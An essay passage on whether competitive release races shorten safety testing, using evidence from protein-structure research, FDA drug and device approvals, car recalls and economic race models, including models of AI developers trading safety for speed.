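# Do competitive release races degrade safety testing? Evidence from regulated industries and lessons for AI labs

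## What a release race is and how its effect on safety is measured

In a release race, rivals hurry to market a comparable product or publish a result before one another. Drug companies race to sell the first medicine of its kind, biologists race to publish, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers race to release new models. Before release, they normally carry out safety testing to find faults that could cause harm, but this takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. The worry is that racing competitors will test less and release products with more faults. Economists and medical researchers have looked for this effect in several industries, most of them much older than AI, and their findings depend a good deal on what they chose to measure.

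In a release race, competitors hurry because each fears that a rival will launch first. Racing is only one form of competition. Firms that compete on price can also let quality slip, for example by buying cheaper components or laying off inspectors, and they would do so even if nobody cared who launched first. The two pressures usually occur together in ordinary markets, so a study that finds worse products after new firms enter may be measuring the effect of cost-cutting. They are easier to separate in science. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, a field where the first team to publish gets most of the credit. These biologists don't compete on price, so if rivalry lowers the quality of their work, haste is the likely cause.

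### Three links from rivalry to harm

The claim that release races endanger the public combines three claims: rivalry shortens testing, shorter testing lets through more escaped defects (faults found only after release), and escaped defects hurt people. Each needs its own evidence, because any one can be false while the others are true.

Take the step from rivalry to shorter testing. A firm in a hurry might hire more testers, run its tests side by side, or save time on something else altogether. Hill and Stein put the matter to 309 structural biologists in a survey experiment. They asked each to imagine a project with promising early results, and told some, at random, that a competing team was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. Those who expected no rival planned to spend 17 months finishing the work, those who expected one only 11. Yet an index of six precautions, such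 as repeating key experiments and reviewing computer code, fell by just 3.4%, and the drop for the more substantive experimental checks was between 5% and 10%. A cut of a third in the schedule went with a much smaller cut in the checking. (These are intentions on a questionnaire, and scientists may like to think of themselves as careful, so the real drop could be larger.)

When a race shortens testing, the number of extra faults that escape depends on how many faults the testers were still finding when they stopped. Suppose testers find half of the remaining faults each month. A product that starts with 100 faults has 25 left after two months and 12.5 after three, so a race that removes the third month lets 12.5 more faults escape. Removing the tenth month also doubles the number that escape, but only from about 0.1 to 0.2.

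Finally, harm depends on what the faults do and how soon somebody repairs them. In the protein field, later teams recovered most of the quality lost to racing, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. That loss was mostly money and effort, but repeating a drug trial does not undo injuries to patients.

### What the usual measures miss

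Testing duration, the time between a product being ready to test and the decision to release it, seems a natural measure of haste but is easy to misread. Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map a wide variety of proteins and who care much less about publishing first. These groups took an average of 0.6 years from collecting their data to depositing the finished structure, against 1.7 years for everyone else, and their structures were better. These averages alone don't show that speed improves quality, because the groups tended to work on simpler proteins and usually skipped the journal article, which other scientists like to have in draft before they release a structure.

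In drug approvals too, a short review can mean either haste or an easy case. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. The FDA commits to deciding on each application by a deadline. Drugs it approved shortly before the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems of other drugs. But drugs it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, probably because the strongest and simplest applications go through quickly. These figures concern the regulator's review, not the company's own testing, but a short testing period is just as hard to interpret.

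Defect rates divide the number of faults by the number of units sold or hours of use, and both figures are unreliable. According to an analysis published by the National Academies, injuries from medical devices are significantly under-reported to the FDA, and the reports lack a denominator. Without one, raw counts can cause needless alarm. Annual device recalls in the United States roughly doubled between 2003 and 2012, but Orthopedics This Week reported that spending on devices rose by 112% between 2001 and 2010, so recalls per dollar of sales may have barely changed.

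For drugs, researchers often count the safety warnings that follow approval, especially boxed warnings, the strongest kind the FDA puts on a label. Of the 222 drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, 32% had at least one withdrawal, new boxed warning or official safety communication, and the first typically came 4.2 years after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study which found that half of all new boxed warnings take more than seven years to appear. Recently approved drugs will therefore look safer than older ones, even if companies rushed the newer drugs.

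Some of this delay is unavoidable. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's account of the same research. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing among 1,000 people. Warnings also depend on how patients use a drug. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found that, among medicines for rare diseases, those the FDA approved for long-term use had later safety events at 2.76 times the rate of the others. Poorer testing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

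Closer scrutiny may also lead to more safety warnings. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that reached patients early on provisional evidence, on condition that their makers ran further studies. Where those studies had to include safety analyses, 12 of 13 drugs later had a safety action, such as a new warning, compared with 24 of 39 where they did not. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active surveillance helps detect harm. The difference is consistent with scrutiny producing warnings, but it is not conclusive, because one group had only 13 drugs and the FDA may have asked for safety analyses where it was already worried.

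### Recalls are decisions

A recall is a decision by a maker or regulator to withdraw or repair a product already on sale. Most recalls follow from a defect that somebody detected and chose to act on. The number of recalls is public. It roughly equals the number of defects, times the share that the maker detects, times the share of those that it decides to recall, but none of these three figures is public.

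Two hypothetical makers each launch a product with 100 defects. One investigates complaints half-heartedly and detects 20% of the defects, while the other detects 40%. Both issue a recall for every defect they detect. The third row of the table shows the less careful maker after a rushed launch.

| Maker | Defects at release | Share detected | Recalls | Defects still in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
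| Less careful | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| More careful | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Less careful, after a rushed launch | 150 | 20% | 30 | 120 |

The more careful maker recalls twice as much as its rival but leaves its customers with fewer faults. The careless maker still recalls less even after its rushed launch, which has 50% more defects.

Greater scrutiny and fuller reporting may explain part of the rise in medical device recalls. The FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014) put the increase at 97%, from 604 in fiscal 2003 to 1,190 in fiscal 2012. Excluding makers of radiology equipment and firms that inspectors had cited for poor reporting of recalls, the increase was 27%. Radiology recalls had jumped after public meetings and press coverage about radiation doses, and the cited firms apparently began to report recalls they had not reported before. The FDA interpreted the overall rise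 as a sign of greater vigilance, a reading that serves its interests. The cardiologist Robert Hauser disputed that reading in the Star Tribune's *FDA report shows medical device recalls climbing*, and recall counts alone cannot show who is right.

Recall counts also combine events of very different severity. The FDA reserves Class I for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and Class III for those unlikely to harm anyone. In the FDA data, firms reported deaths in 25% of Class I recalls but in only 1% of a matched sample of Class II recalls, the middle category. Class I made up about 5% of all recalls in 2012, so a study that counts all recalls equally mostly counts the milder ones.

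Makers choose whether and when to recall a product. All the device recalls in the FDA report were voluntary, and in fiscal 2012 an average of 99 days passed between a firm realising that it needed a recall and the agency's district office learning of it. Carmakers seem to watch one another's recalls. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Wowak and colleagues (2022) analysed 3,117 American car recalls over 48 years, using a statistical model in which each recall can raise the chance of another soon afterwards. They found that 73% of recalls came in clusters, which lasted 34 days on average. The first firm in a cluster had a fall in share price up to 67% larger than the falls of the firms that followed, which gives every firm a reason to wait for another to recall first.

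Clustering alone could have an innocent cause, for example if one maker's recall prompts others to check the same part. The share-price penalty makes strategic delay more plausible, and such delays can be deadly. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) recounts that Toyota and General Motors hesitated after learning of defects linked to 37 and 124 deaths, respectively. The FDA requires device makers to report when they became aware of a defect. The American car regulator had no such rule when Roddel wrote, so researchers could not easily separate slow detection from slow disclosure.

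Lobbying and uncertainty about defects also affect how many recalls carmakers issue and how quickly they decide on them. *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect* (Singh, 2021) found that about $417,000 of extra lobbying by a carmaker was associated with one fewer voluntary recall, and that carmakers act on what they expect the regulator to do. In a sample of 991 car recalls, *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry* (Jia, 2024) found that carmakers decided faster when customers' complaints pointed clearly to the defect than when they were ambiguous.

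### Confounding and comparison groups

Even a perfect measure of defects would not show whether racing caused them. A confounder is a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which can make it look as if one causes the other. In release races, the likely confounder is difficulty. The most valuable products attract the most rivals and may also be the hardest to make safe, such as a drug for a disease that nobody has managed to treat. Crowded races would then produce more defects even if no one hurried.

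Hill and Stein predicted how often scientists would cite each protein structure, using only facts available before the work began, and called this prediction the structure's potential. High-potential structures were over 60% more likely than low-potential ones to end up in a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, judged by measures such as how well they fit the experimental data. Quality may also have been lower because high-potential proteins were harder to work on. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, shrank the quality gap by only about 10%, but this doesn't account for other sources of difficulty that nobody recorded.

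The structural-genomics groups serve as a comparison because they also worked on both important and unimportant proteins but had less reason to race. Hidden difficulty should have affected their work just as much. The quality of their work was roughly 0.26 standard deviations lower for high-potential structures than for low-potential ones. For the other scientists, the drop was about 0.65. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. The same subtraction for time gives a little over four months. Hill and Stein regard these estimates as conservative, since the structural-genomics groups may have raced a little themselves. The calculation assumes that hidden difficulty rose equally with potential in both groups, and scientists who choose to work in structural-genomics groups may differ from the rest in other ways.

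A natural experiment handles that last problem better. An outside event, such as a new law or a court ruling, intensifies the race for some firms but not for similar ones, and researchers compare how the two groups change. Because the firms did not choose their group, their prior habits are less likely to explain the difference. Hill and Stein come close to this by comparing human proteins with similar proteins from other species. The human proteins attract more competition and, in their data, were no more complex. The extra competition was associated with about two months less work and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. The comparison still assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because of the added competition.

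Research on how rivalry affects safety offers three views, and more than one could be right. The first is that racing shortens testing, because a developer that fears a rival will release first skips checks it would otherwise have made. The second is that rivalry rewards safe products, because buyers and investors punish failure and a company whose customers can go elsewhere has more reason to test well. Singh found that recalled cars lost about 10% of their price in the trade market for used vehicles, and Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research, conclude that recalls hurt a firm's share price and its customers' attitudes. The third view blames deadlines and weak review. Its supporters can point to the near-deadline drug approvals, where the regulator set the deadline and a company with no rivals would have faced it too.

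## The view that racing shortens testing

The strongest case for the view that racing shortens testing starts from a developer's decision about when to stop testing a working product, which economists call a stopping problem. Another month of tests removes more defects and makes the product more valuable, but it also gives a rival another month to release first. The argument does not depend on recklessness, because a firm that weighs its own gains and losses correctly will test for less time when it has a rival than when it has none.

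### How pre-emption changes the best time to stop

The following simplified model is only an illustration, but it gives a sense of how large the effect could be. Suppose that a share exp(−km) of a product's defects remains after m months of testing, where a higher k means faster testers. The product's value on release is proportional to the share of defects they have removed. Delay costs the firm in two ways. Revenue loses value at a discount rate of r per month, and a rival releases first with a chance of h per month, which leaves the firm with nothing. The firm's expected reward is therefore proportional to

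(1 − exp(−km)) × exp(−(r + h)m).

More testing raises the first factor and lowers the second. The reward peaks where the two effects balance, which happens when k exp(−km) / (1 − exp(−km)) = r + h. Solving for m gives the best testing time:

m = (1/k) ln(1 + k/(r + h)).

In this example, k is 0.5, so testers find about 39% of the remaining defects each month, and r is 0.05. A firm with no rival (h = 0) tests for 4.8 months and releases its product with 9% of the defects remaining. If h is 0.20, nearly a one-in-five chance of pre-emption each month, the firm tests for 2.2 months and releases with 33% remaining. Testing time falls by a little over half, and the number of escaped defects more than triples.

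A discount rate of 5% a month is high, and might suit a start-up running out of cash. A richer firm with a rate of 1% would test for 7.9 months without a rival and leave 2% of the defects. With the same rival as before, it tests for 2.4 months and leaves 30%. Competition shortens the patient firm's testing more, so that it tests for almost as little time as the impatient one.

The pressure to shorten testing depends on how much a firm loses by coming second. If the runner-up earned as much as the winner, a firm would lose nothing by coming second, and h would drop out of the calculation. If the runner-up earned half as much, the first firm in the example would test for 3.3 months and leave 19% of the defects in place, assuming that it sets its release date in advance and cannot see its rival's progress. Testing should therefore be worst in markets where the first product takes nearly everything,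 and better in those with room for several sellers.

The formula counts a defect only as a loss of value to the firm, so it leaves out any harm to customers that the firm does not pay for. It also treats h as fixed, although the rival faces the same choice and may release sooner because it fears being second. If that doubled h to 0.40, the firm would stop testing after 1.5 months, with 47% of the defects remaining.

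### When rivals respond to each other

In *I Don't "Recall"*, Kim, Koenigsberg and Ofek (2022) modelled a release race between two firms that have each developed an innovation. Each firm can launch at once or first run tests, which rule out any defect but delay the launch. A firm that skips the tests may face a recall, which costs money and damages its reputation. Kim and colleagues found that competition can lead both firms to skip testing even though both would earn more if they committed to testing.

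An example much simpler than their model shows how two identical firms can make the same choice or opposite ones. Each firm earns 50 if both test. A firm that launches while its rival is still testing takes some amount of profit from the rival. An untested launch costs 10 on average in recalls, and a firm that has tested gains 10 on average from customers who leave a rival after a recall.

| Profit moved by launching first | Outcome | Profits |
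| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Both test | 50 each |
| 15 | One rushes, the other tests | 55 for the one that rushes, 45 for the one that tests |
| 30 | Both rush | 40 each |

When launching first is worth only 5, the expected recall costs more than a firm would gain by rushing, so both firms test. At 15, a firm earns more by rushing if its rival tests. If its rival rushes, it earns more by testing, because it picks up customers after the rival's recall, whereas rushing too would earn it only 40. At 30, a firm that tests while its rival rushes would earn only 30, less than it would by rushing too, so both rush and end up worse off than if both had tested. In this example, the firms make different choices only when the advantage of being first is moderate and buyers who abandon a faulty product can switch to a sound one.

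In Kim and colleagues' model, firms can become more inclined to rush as the consequences of a recall get worse, so harsher penalties for failure may not solve the problem. The mechanism involves the possibility of a rival going bankrupt, plausibly because a recall severe enough to ruin a competitor leaves the survivor with the whole market, which makes rushing more attractive. Firms are most willing to skip tests when customers' tastes differ moderately, and less willing when tastes are very similar or very different.

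Recalls mostly hurt the firm and its customers, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a failure is a disaster for everyone, including competitors. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working system is worth 1 to its builder and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

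Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ per unit cut, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is enmity. The same cut makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and five choose 0.4. Enmity has the same effect here as a poor reward for second place in the stopping problem.

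Armstrong and colleagues also found that telling teams how capable their rivals are can increase the danger. In the example with two teams and full enmity, telling both teams each other's capability raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, since a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. They also found that adding teams, which usually raises the risk, can lower it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

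More recent models give different results on the effect of information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several of them and applies its own race model to the White House accord on superintelligence. Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that share the risk of a disaster and found that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. In their model, the firms race endlessly when the risk is low but not when it is high. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety towards speed.

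All of these models assume the disputed claim that a competitor can gain speed by giving up safety. They can therefore show when racing would be most harmful, but not that real competitors behave this way. The best evidence that they do comes from biology.

### Protein structures as a test

Hill and Stein's study of structural biologists uses a stopping problem much like the one above, but adds a decision about whether to enter the race. A scientist first decides how much to invest in starting a project, then how long to work on it before publishing. Quality rises with time, but the first team to publish gets a larger share of the credit than the second. Important projects offer more credit, so more scientists invest in them. Each team then faces a greater threat of being beaten to publication and hurries, so in the model the most important projects end up with the lowest-quality work.

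Testing this requires separate measures of importance, competition, time and quality, which few fields have. Structural biologists upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records how each team obtained its structure. Most teams grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model of the molecule that fits the resulting pattern. They can keep improving the crystal or refining the model until they decide the result is good enough. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

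Their quality score combines three technical measures and is better than the measures in most studies of product safety. Resolution is the finest detail visible in the X-ray data. R-free measures how poorly the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside while building the model. The third measure is the proportion of the protein's backbone that bends at implausible angles. The archive computes or checks all three, so authors cannot inflate their own scores, and none of the measures depends on how interesting the protein is.

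The measures of time and competition are rougher. Hill and Stein measured time from the day a team collected its X-ray data to the day it uploaded the structure. This omits growing the crystal, often the slowest step, and includes writing the paper. They counted a project as a race if a second team had already uploaded the structure of a near-identical protein when the first team's structure became public. About 8% of structures from ordinary laboratories met that definition, which misses any rival that gave up earlier. They measured potential by predicting citations from the protein's type, species, gene and earlier literature. These predictions accounted for about 18% of the variation in how papers actually ranked.

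As the model predicted, structures with high potential attracted more races, took less time and scored worse on quality. The quality gap was 0.7 standard deviations. Roughly three quarters of it remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so it was not simply due to careless people choosing fashionable topics. In that comparison, however, the difference in time was no longer statistically significant. The quality gap also persisted among papers in the same journal.

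Differences of this size can matter in practice. Chemists who design drugs to fit a protein need a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories missed this threshold, and around 45% missed the corresponding one for R-free. Drug developers used structures that met these thresholds more often than those that didn't, though they may also have worked harder on proteins that already looked useful.

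### Are important proteins simply harder?

Adjusting for the size of the molecule barely changed the gap in quality, even though size is a good guide to how hard a protein is to work on. Adding size raised the share of variation in quality that Hill and Stein could explain from about 7% to 21%. Important proteins may still be harder to work on, but for that to explain the gap, the difficulty would have to come from something largely unrelated to size.

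The structural-genomics groups, which had little reason to race, provide better evidence. Their work on proteins of low potential was about as good as everyone else's, and a difference in quality appeared only as potential rose. These groups also spent longer on important proteins than on unimportant ones, which suggests that important proteins are somewhat harder and that a careful scientist should take more time over them. Ordinary laboratories instead spent less time on the important ones, which is hard to explain without competition.

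Hill and Stein's direct comparison of structures that ended up in a race with those that did not fits the argument less well. The raced structures took about five months less, but their quality was almost identical, with a difference of 0.018 standard deviations that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, while the data include only actual rivals. A team that rushed because of an imagined competitor therefore counts as unraced, which makes the difference between the two groups harder to detect.

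The reply is reasonable, but it makes the finding on quality depend on indirect comparisons, such as the one between human proteins and those of other species. Taken literally, that comparison implies that moving from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is not believable. Hill and Stein caution that their data contain no such extreme change, and they rely on the much smaller shifts that do occur. Still, an estimate this large suggests that human proteins may also differ in some other way. The evidence that competition speeds up this work is stronger than the evidence on how much it lowers quality.

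The estimated cost of redoing poor structures is also uncertain. Hill and Stein put each repeat, which usually needed a new crystal, at $120,000. They counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeat structures, depending on how strictly they defined a repeat, which gives $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Varying the price of a structure as well widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The larger count includes repeats that did not improve on the original, and some scientists would presumably have redone even careful work as equipment got better. But the calculation leaves out the delay to anyone who needed a better version for drug research, which took an average of 3.1 years to appear.

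### Scientists overestimate the cost of losing

If fear of pre-emption drives the haste, it matters whether that fear is accurate. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), by the same two economists, examines 1,611 races in the Protein Data Bank. The losing teams had already finished and uploaded their work when a rival's version came out, so they had little chance to change anything in response. Their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners'. That gave the losers 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas many race models assume the loser gets nothing.

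Hill and Stein then surveyed 822 structural biologists. On average, these scientists estimated a 27% chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication, but the rate in the data was about 3%. They expected a beaten paper to lose 59% of its citations and to have a 67% chance of being published, but 85% of beaten papers were published.

Putting the expected and measured penalties into the earlier stopping model shows how much such a mistake could matter. The rows below use the same testers, discount rate and rival (k = 0.5, r = 0.05, h = 0.20) and change only what the runner-up earns. They illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate results for any real laboratory.

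| Runner-up's reward as a share of the winner's | Testing time | Defects left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.2 months | 33% |
| 41%, as the surveyed scientists expected | 3.1 months | 22% |
| 79%, as Hill and Stein measured | 4.2 months | 12% |
| The same as the winner's | 4.8 months | 9% |

A competitor that knew the true penalty would test for about a month longer and release a little over half as many defects. It would test even longer if it also knew how often rivals actually win.

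The scientists' fears have some basis, though. Five years after a race, members of the losing team were about 6% less likely to be still uploading structures, and their later work received 20% fewer citations (34% fewer for newcomers). A single paper's citations therefore understate what a young scientist has at stake. Reputation also affects how the credit is split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one took 65% of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. The 3% figure also leaves out scientists who gave up after learning of a rival halfway through, because the study's main results concern races that both teams finished.

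Some scientific institutions have tried to reduce the penalty for finishing second. Journals including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have promised not to penalise a paper because a rival published shortly before, partly because their editors worried about rushed work. In the early days of structural biology, a team that announced it had crystallised a protein could expect other teams to leave that protein alone while it finished, so the race was over before the careful work began. This custom became too hard to enforce once the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce.

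### How far science resembles safety testing

Hill and Stein say their result should carry over to other fields where losing carries a real penalty and quality comes from steady effort rather than lucky breakthroughs. Much safety testing meets the second condition, for example when engineers work through a long list of possible failures. Testing for a rare side effect is different, because an extra month may reveal either nothing or the one fact that should stop the release.

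Hill and Stein's wider survey suggests that researchers outside protein science respond to competition in the same way. Among 8,237 researchers in ten fields, from ecology to optics, those who imagined a likely rival planned to finish sooner in every field. They also planned fewer precautions in ten of the eleven groups compared, and the reduction was statistically significant in nine. However, the respondents were all academics describing an imaginary project, so the survey is better evidence about scientists in general than about companies.

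Companies face pressures that a laboratory does not, some to test more carefully and some to rush. A poor protein structure seldom injures anyone or leads to a lawsuit or a recall. A drug company has to worry about all three, and it must satisfy a regulator before it can sell anything, so it may protect its tests better than a biologist would. But it also stands to gain far more from launching first. Clinical trials share features of laboratory research and commercial development. In AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, the company accidentally gave some volunteers half a dose, which Hill and Stein attribute to extreme time pressure. As with a poor crystal, more careful analysis could not repair the data, and correcting the study would have meant recruiting new volunteers.

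The protein evidence makes it credible that fear of being beaten to a result shortens careful work and lowers its quality. It can't be used to estimate how many additional dangerous products a race between companies would produce.

### An experiment with an artificial AI race

In a laboratory game, researchers can set the rules of a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. The game adapts a theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

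In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. A Safe move advanced a player by one step and an Unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe moves. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

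A winner who had played Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 60% for some pairs and 90% for others, and later added a 10% version. In the 90% version, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

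Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's taste for gambling would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played. When the maximum risk was 10%, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than at the higher levels, but the researchers added that version only after seeing that people were not behaving as expected.

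Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns and found, most clearly, that players tended to follow an opponent's Unsafe move with one of their own. In the main regressions, an Unsafe move by the opponent roughly doubled the odds of an Unsafe move in the next round. People who began with an Unsafe move also tended to make more of them later. They conclude that rivals can draw each other into risks that neither especially likes, and they argue for policies that relieve the pressure to match a rival, such as monitoring and credible commitments to safety.

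These exploratory results call for caution. Another regression, which allows for lasting differences between groups of players, finds that the odds increase by only about a third, and this estimate is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. It is statistically significant in one version of the main analysis but not in another. It applies to rounds that followed a Safe move by both players, but disappears or reverses after a player's own Unsafe move.

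A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival and a prize to win, and only the size of the risk varied. An Unsafe move paid more in every round whatever the opponent did, so some people would probably have chosen it even without an opponent. Measuring the effect of the race itself would require a comparison group with the same moves, payments and risks but no opponent.

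## The view that rivalry rewards safe products

The stopping model in the last section fixes a firm's reward at the moment of release, but most companies keep selling for years afterwards to customers who remember what went wrong. A firm that ships a dangerous product can lose buyers to a rival, and it may also have to pay for damages and a recall. A monopoly would face damages and recalls too, but its customers couldn't switch to a rival. On this view, competition gives a firm more to lose from a faulty product and so more reason to test.

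### How a reputation can pay for testing

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough on its own to make a firm keep its promises about quality. They assumed that no court enforces those promises, that managers care only about money, and that buyers cannot fully judge a product before buying it. In their model, if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and stop buying from it. Even then, the firm keeps its promise only if its price is far enough above the costs it could avoid or recover by leaving the market. A firm that only breaks even loses nothing when its customers leave. The stream of extra income, which they call a price premium, has to be worth more than the one-off gain from cheating.

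Suppose a firm's reputation earns it a premium of $10 million a year, and the firm discounts future income at 10% a year. If the premium lasts forever, it is worth 10/0.10, or $100 million, today, so a shortcut in testing that saves $60 million but destroys the reputation would lose the firm money. If the firm expects to lose the market in three years whatever it does, the premium is worth only 10/1.1 + 10/1.1² + 10/1.1³, or about $25 million, and the same shortcut is profitable.

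The same arithmetic shows what else can undo the incentive. Each row below changes one thing about the first firm.

| Situation | Value of the premium at risk | Does a $60 million shortcut pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers learn of the fault at once | $100 million | No |
| The fault takes seven years to come to light | $51 million | Yes |
| Buyers have an even chance of tracing the fault to its maker | $50 million | Yes |
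| A rival has a 10% chance each year of taking the market | $45 million | Yes |
| The firm expects to lose the market in three years | $25 million | Yes |

So faults must be visible, traceable to the maker, and found while the maker still has something to lose. Seven years is not an extreme delay, since about half of new boxed warnings on drugs take longer. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, poor quality reduces sales across the whole industry and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. If everyone knows the date on which a firm will close, no price premium is high enough to stop it from cheating. Buyers expect the firm to cheat in its last period and refuse to pay extra then, which leaves it nothing to protect in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, though an uncertain closing date does less damage.

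In the fourth row, the threat of pre-emption that shortens testing also makes a good reputation less valuable. In this example, a chance of pre-emption of about 6% a year is enough to make shorter testing worthwhile. Competition therefore encourages safety by letting customers punish a bad product, but also discourages it by making the firm less sure that it will survive to benefit from a good one.

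Price competition causes a similar difficulty. In Klein and Leffler's model, when rivals drive the price down to cost, the premium disappears and every firm cheats. Buyers who understand this are wary of unusually low prices. Firms compete instead by spending on things they could not resell, such as advertising or an expensive shopfront, and this spending works like a deposit that they forfeit if they cheat. A firm that expects its sales to grow needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to protect. The model supports rivalry in which customers can leave easily but good firms still earn more than their costs.

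### What recalls cost shareholders

If reputations work this way, a recall should cost a company's owners more than its direct costs. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) tested this in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* by comparing a company's share price with the rest of the market around the first news of a recall. An earlier version of their paper, printed in the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984), covers 32 recalls of drugs and other medical products between 1974 and 1982. The makers' shares fell by an average of 6.1% relative to the market over about two weeks. Direct costs, such as destroying the recalled products, came to only 0.5% of the companies' value, so shareholders lost about 12 times that amount. In the five cases where the product was withdrawn from sale altogether, the average fall was 12.2%.

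The conference version also covers 116 large recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler from 1967 to 1981. Their shares fell by 1.6% on average, and by 2.5% from 1975 onward. That works out at roughly $200 per recalled car in 1981 prices, while General Motors spent about $35 a car on its recalls in 1982. The true cost may be slightly higher, because share prices already reflect the chance of a recall. If investors see a probability p of a recall that would cost K, the news lowers the price by only (1 − p)K. Jarrell and Peltzman put p at about 0.1 for a typical two-week period, so a 1.6% fall would imply a cost of 1.8%.

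It is less clear that customers punished these companies. Jarrell and Peltzman cite a study in which sales of a recalled car model fell by about 5% in the month of the announcement, with no sign of a longer decline. They estimate that such a fall would cost the maker under $2 million in profit, compared with an average loss in share value of $141 million. Rivals' shares also fell, although they should have risen if buyers were switching. Shares in other drug makers fell by 1.2% on average during a competitor's recall, and General Motors shares lost more during recalls by Ford and Chrysler than during the company's own. Investors may have expected stricter regulation or doubted the whole category of product, and neither reaction would reward the safer firm.

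Courts could account for some of the loss. Under strict liability, which is now established law in the United States and the European Union, a maker must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. But it can take years for victims to receive damages. A. H. Robins lost about $150 million in market value in 1974, when its Dalkon Shield contraceptive was implicated in deaths. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated the present value of the eventual legal costs at $38 million and thought the company's market value had fallen by more than its mistake would cost. In 1985 the claims drove Robins into bankruptcy. The threat of damages was therefore much greater than the estimate implied, though a bankrupt company cannot pay its victims in full.

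Gerard Butters, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, accepted that such losses must encourage careful quality control, but in his comments in the agency's volume he warned against reading too much into them. Investors may overreact, and nobody had compared the losses with the harm to users. The losses also follow a recall, so a maker that hides a fault avoids them. And because the FDA was already policing these drugs, the figures don't measure how well reputation would work without a regulator.

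### How well the evidence on cars has held up

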